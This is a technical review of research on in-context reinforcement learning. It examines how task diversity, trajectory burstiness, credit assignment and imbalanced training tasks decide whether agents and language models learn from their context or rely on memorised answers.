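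Seth and colleagues suggest that the cause is a form of primacy bias, in which what a network learns first shapes everything it learns later, but they have not tested this directly. The improvement did not return with larger networks, a transformer memory, extra practice on earlier sets, separate outputs for each set or a method that keeps replacing little-used units. The same plateau appeared with randomly generated *Kinetix* puzzles.

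Primacy bias fits the agent's scores better than lack of practice does, because every set received 100 million steps, yet the agent reached 0.93 on the first set and only 0.81 on the set it had just been practising. Greater diversity did, however, leave less practice for each recipe. The 100 million steps allowed at least 390,000 episodes per set, about a sixth of which used the deepest recipes. That guarantees about 250 episodes for each of those recipes with $n=256$, compared with about 4,000 with $n=16$. Giving the high-diversity agent more time on each set would help to separate the two explanations.

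### Evidence for a switch

The experiments differ in more than their worlds:

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | What the network learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdA, two pools | Number of worlds and games together | Generator, teacher, training steps | Reward |
| AdA, empty room | Terrain | Number of games, rough number of tasks | Reward |
| OmniRL | Number of tasks | Generator, number of recordings | Best actions |
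| World models, cart and pole | Number and range of environments | Approximate amount of data | Observations |
| Banyan, ten sets | Topologies and layouts together | Training steps per set | Reward |

The best evidence that the number of tasks matters comes from OmniRL, where changing only that number raised the gain on new tasks from 17.9% to nearly 85%. But OmniRL was trained on an expert's answers, so it didn't have to learn from reward to use its context. AdA learned from reward and did better with more worlds and games, though the separate effect of each is unknown. For agents that choose actions, the evidence on the range of tasks comes from less controlled comparisons, such as that of Garnet with AnyMDP. Banyan shows, only for learning in the weights, that the shape of a task can matter more than its layout or objects.

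In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe OmniRL's result as a switch from task identification to task learning, and say it requires at least 10,000 tasks. Their four training sets are too far apart in size to establish this. The gain at 1,000 tasks, 38.0%, lies between the extremes, as it would if the ability grew gradually. A test like Kirsch and colleagues' would involve training OmniRL many times at each of several set sizes between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. If the gains on new tasks fell into a low group and a high group, with few in between, they would indicate a switch.

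AdA does not show whether reward-trained agents need a minimum number of training games to learn in context. Agents trained on either pool improved with practice, so even the small pool was above any such threshold. A decisive test in XLand would start with far fewer games, perhaps a few dozen, and add more while keeping the worlds the same. Scores on the training games would then show whether the agents trained on the fewest games had memorised the rules or failed to learn.

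## Agents trained on recorded play

OmniRL learned by predicting actions in stored recordings. The designer of such an agent also chooses what the context contains at each prediction, which affects whether the agent learns to use the context.

Suppose each recording shows an expert walking straight to the room with the key, and a network has to predict which of the ten rooms that is. Without help it lacks 3.3 bits of information. An earlier recording from the same house supplies them, while a recording from another house supplies nothing. Let $b$ be the share of training sequences that include an earlier recording from the same house, and $f$ the share of houses whose key position the weights hold. Using the context then saves, on average,

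$$b\,(1-f)\,\log_2 10\ \text{bits per prediction}$$

With $b=1$ and no houses memorised, that is 3.3 bits. It falls to 0.03 bits if the network has memorised 99% of the houses. It is zero if the sequences never pair recordings from the same house, however many houses there are.

### Imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on recordings of other agents as they learned. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved its whole history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last skilled ones. The transformer then learned to predict each action $a_t$ from the history $h_{t-1}$ and the current observation $o_t$ by minimising

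$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\ln P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

where $n$ runs over the tasks. After training, the weights stay fixed and the context fills up with the transformer's own play.

In such a recording, the learner may wander from a given spot in an early episode and head straight for the goal from the same spot in a later one. To predict the learner's actions, the network has to infer from the history how much the learner has learned so far. If the network does this well, it will also tend to choose slightly better actions than those in its context, and so improve as it plays.

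Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent cannot identify from what it sees. In Dark Room, the goal is an invisible square on a nine-by-nine grid. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives $81^2=6{,}561$ possible tasks. They also used a three-dimensional water maze with a hidden platform. The transformer improved from episode to episode in all three environments. It matched RL² on the grids and came within 13% of it in the water maze.

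The context had to be long enough to show improvement. In-context learning first appeared with about one episode of history, but near-optimal learning required two to four. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) tested the effect of a short window at test time by interrupting a bandit problem halfway with irrelevant steps. A transformer with a short window lost its earlier experience and had to explore again, while one that compressed old history into a small memory continued where it had left off. A short window can therefore flatten an agent's learning curve even if the agent hasn't memorised its training tasks.

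### What stored answers are worth to an imitator

Ma and colleagues also derive what a perfect imitator would do. If $x$ is the history so far and $M$ a task, its probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\sum_M P(M\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,M)$$

They interpret this as the network inferring the task and then acting as the source algorithm would in it. But a learning algorithm is not told the task either, and picks each action from its history alone. If the network sees that whole history, $P(a\mid x,M)$ is the same for every task, and the sum reduces to the algorithm's own action probabilities. Stored answers to the training tasks then cannot improve the prediction.

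In practice, the network receives only part of the experience that the algorithm learned from. In Laskin and colleagues' grid tasks, the source algorithm pooled the experience of 100 copies of the agent, but each recording shows only one copy. A network that has memorised the training tasks can partly fill in what the recording leaves out, so memorisation is still somewhat useful.

One of their bandit experiments shows how training by imitation differs from training on reward. The good arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in testing. RL² learned well on problems like those it had trained on but did poorly when the pattern was reversed. The imitator did nearly as well as UCB, the hand-designed strategy it had copied. An agent trained on reward benefits from memorising that odd-numbered arms are usually better. UCB starts with no preference among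 the arms, so memorising this does little to help an imitator predict UCB's choices.

### Why expert recordings failed

For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer with equally long contexts, but only on recordings of fully trained agents. In Dark Room and the water maze, its performance on new tasks stayed flat or fell. They attribute this to the lack of exploration in the recordings, since an agent has to explore a new task first.

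A perfect expert starting from the centre of Dark Room reaches any of the 81 squares within eight steps. If eight steps pass without reward, no expert could have produced that history in any task, so $P(M\mid x)$ is undefined and the training data don't determine what the network should do next. More training tasks would not help, because expert recordings for all 81 goals still contain no searching.

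The network trained on expert play used its context. When Laskin and colleagues gave it a partly trained agent's play as context, it performed slightly better than that agent and then stopped improving. Algorithm Distillation, given the same context, kept improving until it was nearly optimal. A network that had memorised its training tasks would have ignored the partly trained agent's play, so memorisation does not explain why the expert-trained network failed to improve when it started with an empty context.

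The training data can also put exploratory play in the context while still using the expert's actions as targets. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained this way. It receives a set of experiences from a task and one further state, and predicts the best action in that state. OmniRL's training on AnyMDP is similar. Training then includes unsuccessful histories, each paired with the right action.

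### From 1 task to 2,424

Training on recordings of learning was not enough to make a network learn in context. Laskin and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of Dark Key-to-Door tasks and tested each one on the same new tasks for 300 episodes. Assuming the training tasks were chosen at random, the third column below estimates how often a new task has its key where some training task had its key and its door where some training task had its door.

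| Training tasks | Share of all tasks | Key and door squares both familiar (estimate) | In-context learning on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% | None |
| 9 | 0.1% | 1% | None |
| 18 | 0.3% | 4% | None |
| 37 | 0.6% | 14% | Some |
| 75 | 1% | 37% | Some |
| 151 | 2% | 72% | Some |
| 1,212 | 18% | nearly 100% | Best |
| 2,424 | 37% | nearly 100% | Best |

With 18 tasks, the network had seen learners succeed on only a fifth of the possible key squares, and it may never have learned to look elsewhere. Limited coverage of the squares does not explain everything, because with 151 tasks performance was still not good overall, even though most new combinations consisted of familiar squares.

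Limited storage is an unlikely explanation here too. Storing one task takes 12.7 bits, so 2,424 tasks take about 31,000 bits. The transformer's layers have about 1.1 million parameters, which can store about 4 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Laskin and colleagues also hid 30% of the inputs at random during training to limit overfitting. They do not report scores on the training tasks, so the networks trained on 18 or fewer tasks may have learned to identify tasks, or may have learned nothing useful.

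### Several recordings from the same level

In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) returned to training on expert recordings, but they also gave the agent expert demonstrations at test time so that it did not have to explore. They used the dungeon puzzles of MiniHack and the video games of Procgen, where a program generates many levels of each game. They call each game a task, but in this report each level is a task.

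The first experiment changed only how the recordings were arranged. Two transformers learned from recordings of experts crossing 100,000 levels of a six-room dungeon. One received a single recording at a time, and the other received sequences of several recordings from the same level. Both were then given one demonstration of a labyrinth, a game neither had trained on. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and bumping into walls lowers the score slightly. The first transformer averaged −0.323 and the second 0.780.

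Raparthy and colleagues define trajectory burstiness as the probability that a training sequence contains at least two recordings from the same level. It corresponds to $b$ in the key search. All the recordings in a sequence came from the same game, so a sequence that didn't repeat a level still showed how the game works, but not the way through the current level. Higher burstiness improved performance after one demonstration, and the best results came when every sequence repeated a level.

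Identical recordings were less useful than similar ones. If a game has no randomness, two expert recordings of a level may match step for step, and the network can predict the second by copying the first. Raparthy and colleagues added randomness by sometimes making the game repeat the agent's previous action. Training on these recordings improved results in the new game, whether or not that game was random.

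In the main experiments, the transformer trained on 12 games and was tested on four others. In both collections, its scores on the new games rose with the number of demonstrations. In MiniHack, it beat both a transformer trained on single recordings and a lookup table that repeated the demonstrator's action in the same state.

To measure the effect of variety, the researchers divided about 100,000 levels among 1, 4, 8 or 12 MiniHack games. Performance on new games improved as the number of training games rose to eight, then levelled off. It also improved when the agent was given no demonstration, so the agent had also learned something general in its weights from the extra games. Part of the gain may come from the particular games added, because the set of eight includes a small maze that was missing from the sets of one and four, and two of the five test games are larger mazes of the same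 type.

On those larger mazes, the agent scored fairly well but seldom chose the demonstrator's action in states that the demonstration covered. Raparthy and colleagues conclude that it was relying on its weights. In the labyrinth, it scored well and matched the demonstrator closely. In a memory game with four possible exits, it matched the demonstrator but scored badly, because it could not undo even one mistake. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent is using the context.

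On new levels of the 12 training games, a demonstration made little difference because the network's weights already contained enough skill to play them. The network had still learned to use demonstrations in games it did not know, probably because it was trained to predict exact actions. An expert may have several good routes through a level, and a second recording helps the network predict which one the expert took, even if another would also have won. Training only on winning would not have rewarded using the recording in this way.

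### Learning or copying

In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) question what success in grids such as Dark Room means. Only an agent that uses its context can solve these grids, so improving performance shows that the agent uses it, but the agent may only be copying what worked before. In a game without randomness, Raparthy and colleagues' lookup table plays a demonstrated level perfectly by copying. Dark Room always starts the agent in the centre, so replaying one lucky episode would be enough to solve it.

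Copying is still in-context learning, but a narrow form that fails when the agent has to reach a known goal from an unfamiliar place. Algorithm Distillation appears to do more than copy, because it improved on the play it was shown from half-trained agents and succeeded in Dark Key-to-Door, where episodes start at random squares.

Schmied and colleagues' agent searches its past experience for passages that resemble the current situation and gives only those to the transformer. In training, this worked better than adding random passages, even from the same task. They think retrieval helps by making the sequences bursty. On mazes, it was the only one of four methods to improve over 30 episodes. However, after training on 100 mazes, it averaged about 0.65 reward in those mazes but about 0.4 in new ones.

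None of the four methods improved across episodes on new tasks in more complex settings. These settings were two sets of simulated robot tasks and Procgen, which was split into the same 12 training games and four test games that Raparthy and colleagues had used. The agents could observe everything relevant in these environments, which weakens the incentive to use context. Schmied and colleagues also suggest that the training tasks were too few or too similar, and say it is unclear how much diversity would be enough. For Procgen they had recordings from 200 levels per game, compared with Raparthy and colleagues' 10,000. Schmied and colleagues' agents also had to learn from their own play instead of an expert's, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the number of levels.

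They point to another weakness of predicting actions. The training objective doesn't depend on whether an action was good, so after a poor action the network may treat its own mistake as evidence of what to do and repeat it.

### What one such transformer computes

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the internals of a three-layer transformer to find out what it had learned. They trained it like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, on five-by-five grids with a hidden reward. Each task represented the squares with new random numbers, so the network could not recognise a square from training. Its context was a record of exploration of the grid.

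In new grids, the network often went straight to the reward after encountering it only once. When the context showed only a roundabout route, a network that could only copy would have followed it. This network took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, often through squares it had never seen, compared with 2% for random choices.

Fang and Rajan's analysis suggests how the network did this. Its first two layers linked neighbouring steps in the record until each square had a position on an internal map. The network then worked out the direction from its current square to the reward and moved that way. In branching mazes, it instead learned to mark the remembered steps on the path from the entrance to the reward. It followed those steps when it was on that path and otherwise backed up towards the entrance.

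Neither method is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The network did not use estimates of each square's value to choose, and it still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to the steps between its position and the goal. Both methods also depend on knowledge stored in the weights. All the grids had the same open layout, and heading straight for the goal would presumably fail in a grid with walls. The random codes made memorising the appearance of squares useless, but the network could still store the geometry that the tasks shared.

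### What the proofs establish

Mathematical work asks why training should produce such networks at all. The value-predicting transformer in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* trains on reward instead of recorded actions. Each of its layers can carry out one round of temporal-difference learning, which corrects a state's estimated value using the reward and the estimate for the next state:

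$$w\leftarrow w+\sum_i\left(R_{i+1}+\gamma\,w^\top\phi_{i+1}-w^\top\phi_i\right)\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ describes the $i$-th state in the context, $R_{i+1}$ is the reward that follows it, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $w$ holds the current value estimates. The paper proves that parameters that make the layers do this minimise the training loss as the number of layers goes to infinity.

Training found these parameters in experiments with a 30-layer network and 20,000 random tasks. It found them even when the training target was the total reward that followed each state, with no temporal-difference step, so the network had not simply copied its training algorithm.

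The proof does not show how many tasks are necessary, because it holds for any collection of tasks, even a single one. With one task, storing the right values would presumably minimise the loss too, and diversity matters because it rules this out. The theorem assumes that the context contains a complete description of the task.

*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) extends the theory to choosing actions and makes task diversity an explicit condition. A two-layer transformer learns to reproduce the updates of Q-learning. If the tasks are varied enough and the weights start close enough to a solution, their distance from it shrinks exponentially during training. A temperature $\tau$ measures how far the transformer is from exact Q-learning, which always uses the value of the best next action. Halving $\tau$ multiplies the number of training steps needed by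 up to 32. On unseen tasks, the trained transformer did about as well as Q-learning. But Q-learning also supplied the training targets, so the result explains how a network can learn an algorithm from a teacher but does not explain how one arises from reward.

### Larger collections of recordings

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods to 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, driving and the heating of buildings. It uses 710 million steps of recorded play from these tasks and keeps another 46 tasks for testing. Its network has 928 million parameters and trains like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, with the steps in its context in random order. Tasks with the same kinds of input and output share an encoder, so the choice of encoder does not reveal which of those tasks the network is performing.

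On held-out tasks, the agent received up to 2,500 steps of expert play. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the expert 100%, it reached 102% in driving, 100% in a set of control problems, 92% in one building simulator and 78% in another. An earlier version, trained by Algorithm Distillation on less than a third as much data, had done well on its training tasks but poorly on new ones. On unseen robot manipulation tasks, the new version scored 63 points higher than the earlier one. The two versions differed in both training method and amount of data, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

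On its training tasks, the network came close to expert level in four of the ten domains in its first episode, when its context was empty. Adding expert play to the context raised its scores on training tasks by only 4.1% on average. As in Raparthy and colleagues' games, the network relied mostly on its weights for familiar tasks but could still use demonstrations on new ones.

*Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) describes another large transformer trained on recordings from many environments. The tests mostly used environments from the training set, and the paper does not establish whether the model learned strategies that transfer or behaviour specific to each environment.

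## Language-model agents that must discover hidden rules

Language models hold a great deal of knowledge in their weights before reinforcement learning begins. A model that has read about Minesweeper or the Linux terminal has less to learn from its own experience. Chen and colleagues, at Alibaba, therefore built puzzles around rules that a program generates, so the model can't have read them anywhere.

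Their training method, Connect the Dots, gives a model a series of puzzles that share hidden rules. After each puzzle, the model writes itself a hint for the next one. Chen and colleagues call each puzzle a task and the shared rules an environment. In this report, the shared rules define the task and each puzzle is an episode, as each search for a new object was in ReLIC's houses.

### Hints and credit for later success

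After each episode, the model receives its previous hint, a record of the episode, and the reward, and writes a revised hint. The program adds this hint to the instructions for the next episode. In the experiments with the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, nothing else carries over, so the hint must include anything from past episodes that the model will need later.

Training credits each episode with its own reward and those that follow. If a trial has $S$ episodes, numbered from 0, and $r_\ell$ is the reward in episode $\ell$, the credit for episode $j$ is

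$$R_j=\frac{1}{S-j}\sum_{\ell=j}^{S-1} r_\ell$$

The program runs eight trials of the same series and compares each episode's credit with the average at that position. Hints receive credit the same way, from the episodes that follow, and get a small extra reward for using the right format.

Suppose a model plays two trials of four episodes each. In the first trial, it fails two episodes while testing the controls, then succeeds in the other two. In the second, it succeeds by luck in the first episode and fails the other three. The opening episode gets a credit of 0.5 in the first trial and 0.25 in the second, so training favours the failed episode that revealed the controls. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single episodes would favour the lucky success.

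Lin and colleagues used a coarser scheme that gives every step of a trial the same credit, based on the total number of wins in that trial. Chen and colleagues tried this scheme on their first game, and the model did not learn effectively. Poor credit assignment is therefore another possible cause of a flat curve, even when the tasks reward using context.

### Shuffled controls

That game, FrozenLake-Obscure, adapts a standard exercise in which a player must cross a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole. The model sees the whole map, which is four or five squares wide in training, and has at most eight moves. Its choices are labelled Direction 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of up, down, left and right. The program shuffles which label stands for which direction in every environment, then keeps the labels fixed throughout a trial.

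The four controls can be arranged in 24 ways, so the model initially lacks about 4.6 bits of information about which arrangement it faces. The same map requires different choices under different arrangements, so the tasks are mutually exclusive and memorising a route does not help. Once the model has seen what three of the controls do, it can infer the fourth.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on trials of four episodes, with these approximate success rates:

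| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First episode | 18% | 45% |
| Fourth episode | 28% | 76% |
| Gain within the trial | 10 points | 31 points |

More training can't raise first-episode success above a certain limit, because the model doesn't yet know the controls. If there are holes on three sides of the starting square, the first move fails 75% of the time. On other maps, the shortest route takes nearly all the available moves, leaving none for testing the controls. By the fourth episode, the model can have worked out the controls and written them down. One of its hints listed what all four controls do, followed by general advice such as planning a safe path.

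The model had little opportunity to memorise individual puzzles, because training made a single pass through a set of 50,000. But it could easily store all 24 arrangements and use its context only to choose among them. As in the key search, identifying the task from a complete list works as well as learning from scratch. FrozenLake-Obscure can therefore show that a model uses its experience, but not that it has learned a more general way of finding things out.

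The instructions also make the problem easier, because the model doesn't have to discover for itself that there is something to learn. They state that the meaning of the controls is unknown, suggest finding it by trial and error, and mention that the information may help with later puzzles.

### Invented recipes and other domains

Alchemy-Random has many more possible rules. The model combines pairs of elements to make a target element, and the program draws the recipes at random for each environment. The elements have invented names, such as "hjklt" and "joouk", so that the model can't guess the recipes from its training data. With real names, it might guess that fire and water make steam.

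In one example, the model started with four elements and needed four correct combinations to reach the target. Four elements make ten possible pairs, counting an element paired with itself, and the seven elements available before the last combination make 28. The standard version allows eight attempts, so it is difficult to find the whole chain by chance. A list of recipes that worked and pairs that failed is useful even when the next target is different.

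A model trained only on FrozenLake-Obscure also improved on Alchemy-Random, so part of what it learned was not specific to the four controls. It also did better on larger frozen lakes and in trials of eight episodes, twice as long as those in training. Training on both games together gave similar results, although progress was less steady.

Results from a simulated computer terminal are harder to interpret. The model scored higher there after training on the frozen lakes, but when each episode posed a different problem, it did no better in later episodes than in earlier ones. Chen and colleagues think this was because the problems in a series had too little in common. The model did improve when it repeated the same problem.

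They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on three kinds of science and engineering problem:

- **Finding an equation.** The model takes measurements of a physical system and tries to infer the equation that governs it.
- **Controlling a system.** It steers a system with unknown parameters towards a target state, then sees how the system responded.
- **Crossing a grid.** Each square has a hidden cost, and the model learns the costs near its route after each crossing.

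On the grid, the untrained model did better in its first episode than in later ones, apparently because its own hints and the partly revealed map confused it. After training, it scored higher later in the series than at the start on all three kinds of problem. Chen and colleagues trained a specialist for each kind and combined them into a single model, which clearly outperformed the newer Qwen3.8-27B and nearly matched the larger Qwen3.8-Max. The comparison favours the combined model, because it had been trained on these kinds of problem and Qwen3.8-Max ran on its low reasoning setting.

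### When a model can succeed from scratch

Chen and colleagues warn that training may become ordinary task-by-task learning when a model can earn full reward on each puzzle without hints. They leave open whether such training could still teach the model to use its experience, perhaps because written feedback from earlier episodes changes how it learns.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on games with and without hidden information. Their agent makes up to three attempts at the same task and writes a reflection after each failure. The share of first-attempt failures that it solves on the second attempt follows from their published success rates:

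| Environment | Hidden at the start | Ordinary training | Training across attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Nothing | 3% | 17% |
| Minesweeper | Positions of the mines | 6% | 40% |
| WebShop | Products on offer | 5% | 52% |

The gain was smallest in Sokoban, where the agent can see the whole puzzle. There was still some gain, probably because the agent solved only 42% of puzzles on its first attempt and could learn from its mistakes. Some of the difference between the two methods may come from variety instead of learning. Ordinary training made the agent's play more uniform, so it was more likely to repeat a failed attempt, while training across attempts preserved more of the original model's variety.

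In these experiments, the agent did better with short reflections in its context than with a complete record of its moves. It solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts with only the reflections, 34.8% with only the record, and 55.9% with both. In a text-based simulation, it also did better than an ordinarily trained agent on two kinds of household chore it had not trained on. It completed 81.0% of those that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the ordinarily trained agent, and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%.

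*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to maximise the reward of the final episode and extends this kind of training to games with several agents. An agent trained this way can give up reward in early episodes to learn about its opponents.

### Only a few hidden rules

Chen and colleagues' program can keep making new rules, but *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a small, fixed set of rules for each game. Each trial consists of ten games that share a hidden rule. In one type of game, the model guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns whether each guess is too high or too low. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. But the same three numbers keep coming up, so a model that notices this needs at most three guesses.

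Three older commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often began later games by halving the whole range again. In one trial with a different hidden rule, Gemini still started in the middle, even though its reasoning included the fact that all nine earlier answers lay near the bottom of the range.

Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B either on single games or on whole trials, then tested it on three training rules and on one it had not met. The table gives the total reward over ten games for four of their six environments:

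| Game | Rules | Untrained | Trained on single games | Trained on whole trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | Training | 2.23 | 3.36 | 5.78 |
| | New | 2.82 | 4.03 | 6.11 |
| Mastermind | Training | 4.32 | 5.12 | 7.13 |
| | New | 3.46 | 3.48 | 4.29 |
| Word Ladder | Training | 5.35 | 8.80 | 9.20 |
| | New | 7.42 | 9.25 | 9.35 |
| Secretary | Training | 4.58 | 7.07 | 7.60 |
| | New | 4.33 | 4.43 | 4.31 |

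In number guessing, the model trained on whole trials kept its advantage under the new rule. Word Ladder, in which the player changes one word into another step by step, is closer to the case Chen and colleagues warn about. Training on single games was nearly enough, and the model trained on whole trials improved by only 1% between the first game and the last.

In Secretary, the trained models seem to have memorised the training rules. Candidates in this game arrive one at a time, and the player must accept or reject each one. Training on single games raised the total score from 4.58 to 7.07. The model had no earlier games to learn from during this training, so it must have stored something in its weights that suited the three training rules. Under the new rule, both trained models did about as well as the untrained one. The untrained model's score barely changed between the two sets of rules,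 so the new rule was probably not much harder.

Training on several games did not clearly solve this problem. Mittal and colleagues trained a model on three games and tested it on a fourth, repeating this with four different test games. On average, the trained models earned 14% more total reward than the untrained model. In number guessing, however, reward still fell by 9% between the first and last games of a trial, so the higher total there does not show that the model learned within the trial.

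They also had one model play the first games of a trial and another take over with the full history. In number guessing, the reward from the later games rose by 13% to 30% when the model trained on whole trials played those games, but by only 0.7% to 17% when it played the earlier ones. Training on whole trials therefore mainly taught the model to use what the earlier games had revealed.

Lin and colleagues' results fit this pattern. After failing its first attempt at an unfamiliar maze game or similar puzzle, their agent visited an average of 4.69 new states on its second attempt. An agent trained on single episodes visited almost as many, 4.11. But by the third episode of Mastermind, Lin and colleagues' agent succeeded 59% of the time, while the other agent succeeded only 21% of the time, less often than the untrained model (27%).

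The agent trained on only five kinds of game, with 512 instances of each. Each of the 100 training updates used 64 trials, four per instance, so training covered about 1,600 of the 2,560 instances. The model therefore had little chance to memorise particular instances, even though it saw few kinds of game. A pretrained language model may also need fewer kinds of game than a network trained from scratch, because it can already read instructions and reason about feedback.

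### How unbalanced tasks create a habit

A model can also learn to ignore its context without storing answers to many tasks. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem that has two actions and two possible contexts. The context gives the rewards for actions 1 and 2, and is $(0.6,\,0.4)$ with probability $\rho$ and $(0.4,\,0.6)$ otherwise. The best rule is to pick the action with the larger number.

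For a context $(z_1,z_2)$, the policy chooses action 1 with probability

$$\sigma(w_1z_1-w_2z_2+b_1-b_2),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ let the policy respond to the context, while the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ favour an action whatever the context. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how strongly the policy prefers the correct action in each context:

$$m_1=0.6w_1-0.4w_2+b_1-b_2,\qquad m_2=-0.4w_1+0.6w_2-b_1+b_2$$

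The expected reward is then

$$J=\rho\left(0.4+0.2\,\sigma(m_1)\right)+(1-\rho)\left(0.4+0.2\,\sigma(m_2)\right)$$

Training starts with all four parameters at zero, where the slope of $\sigma$ is 1/4. Differentiating $J$ gives the initial direction of learning:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_1}=0.05(\rho-0.4),\quad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_2}=0.05(0.6-\rho),\quad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b_1}=-\frac{\partial J}{\partial b_2}=0.05(2\rho-1)$$

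| Initial rate of change | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| $w_2$ | 0.005 | −0.010 |
| $b_1$ | 0 | 0.030 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | −0.030 |
| $m_1$, preference for the correct action in context 1 | 0.001 | 0.076 |
| $m_2$, preference for the correct action in context 2 | 0.001 | −0.074 |

With balanced contexts, the biases stay at zero and the two weights grow together. The policy slowly improves in both contexts, and its choice depends only on the context. At $\rho=0.8$, the policy learns to choose action 1 in both contexts. It learns this about 75 times as fast as the balanced policy learns to follow the context, because the two contexts look similar and a bias affects both fully.

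The habit of always choosing action 1 also earns most of the available reward. It yields $0.4+0.2\rho$ on average, or 0.56 at $\rho=0.8$, compared with 0.6 for following the context. Following the context therefore adds $0.2(1-\rho)$. This gain has the same form as the saving of $18(1-f)$ in the key search, but here the agent has stored a single preference instead of the answers to many tasks.

In principle, the policy eventually learns to follow the context for any $\rho$ strictly between 0 and 1. But as the habit strengthens, the policy rarely tries action 2, so it gets almost no signal that action 2 would be better in the second context. In a simulation at $\rho=0.8$, the habit still dominated after 800,000 updates. A rough solution of the noise-free equations suggests that the habit would last for more than $10^{15}$ updates at the same learning rate.

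Chen and colleagues then penalise the size of the parameters, as a stand-in for a network's limited capacity. They subtract 0.00005 times the sum of the four squared parameters from the expected reward.

The balanced policy still follows the context and picks the correct action about 93% of the time. At $\rho=0.8$, the habit of always favouring the same action becomes permanent. For an equally strong preference, the penalty is 125 times as large if the preference follows the context as it is if the preference is always for the same action. Following the context would still score higher after the penalty (about 0.569 versus 0.559), but training settles on the habit before it can find the better rule. Policies trained at $\rho=0.4$ or $0.6$ lost this habit, while those trained at 0.3 or below, or at 0.7 or above, did not.

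A penalty on weights helped Yin and colleagues' few-shot models because it discourages complicated functions, and recognising 50 objects takes one. Here the penalty favours the habit, which is simpler than the rule that uses the context. More tasks with the same imbalance would not help either. The remedy is to make each action correct about equally often, as FrozenLake-Obscure does by shuffling the controls. Even if most routes lead down and to the right, each numbered control is as likely as any other to mean down or right.

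This analysis uses a policy with only four parameters, so it shows how such a habit can form but not how common such habits are in language models.

### Lessons stored as text

An agent can also store what it learns in notes instead of changing its weights. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, November 2026) tests this approach. Its system, SimplEvo, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control simulated robots from camera images. One set of tests, EBench, has 26 jobs for a two-armed robot, such as loading a dishwasher, making a sandwich or putting a peg in a hole.

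For each job, the model practises in up to 15 training episodes and rewrites its notes after each one. The notes then stay fixed while it attempts new test scenes. Its success rate across 510 scenes was 81.7%, compared with 46.7% for the same model without these notes. Both versions could consult a demonstration of the job and a written summary of it.

For 15 of the jobs, some test scenes reused a layout from the training episodes and others had a new one:

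| Agent | Layouts seen in training | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| With its own notes | 83.1% | 87.5% |
| Without notes | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| Without notes, with a trained robot policy to call on | 77.2% | 69.6% |

The agent without notes had not practised on either group of layouts, so its lower score on the second group suggests that those layouts were harder. The notes therefore seem to have helped more in new layouts than in familiar ones. The exact difference is uncertain because some jobs had only two or three tests in familiar layouts.

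The agent can still memorise training layouts in its notes, even though its weights never change. Yao and colleagues instructed the model to treat positions measured in one scene as evidence and not as commands for another. They then checked how often the robot moved an arm to within a centimetre of a position in its notes. In successful episodes on new layouts, the median share of such movements was 11%. On seven jobs where the layout never changed, it was 76%, compared with 3% for the agent without notes.

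Stored positions are useful when the layout is fixed, but they are not always reliable. Of the 93 failures in the EBench tests, 41 involved substantial reuse of stored positions, and 27 of those were on jobs with a fixed layout. In each of the 20 episodes of the nut-tightening job (14 successes and six failures), more than half of the movements matched positions in the notes.

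## Tests that separate adaptation from recall

SimplEvo's notes are plain text that anyone can read, but most trained agents store their memory as lists of numbers. Researchers can still learn what such an agent uses by removing or replacing its context and seeing what changes. Two studies from October 2026 did this, one with small agents trained on reward and the other with language models.

### Removing the memory

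*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* tests a transformer that attends directly to at most its last 32 steps. Anything older has to fit into a short summary, which the network rewrites every 32 steps. One test is an eight-by-eight version of Dark Key-to-Door, in which the agent searches for an invisible key and door. Each trial lasts 500 steps, and each episode lasts at most 50 actions.

The agent reached the door in about 15% of first episodes and more than 80% of ninth episodes. A version without the summary stayed near its first-episode rate. Over the whole trial, the agent reached the door 29.1 times on average, compared with 2.0 for the version without the summary. Repeated attempts alone therefore do not produce the rise. ReLIC's baselines without access to earlier episodes showed the same for houses.

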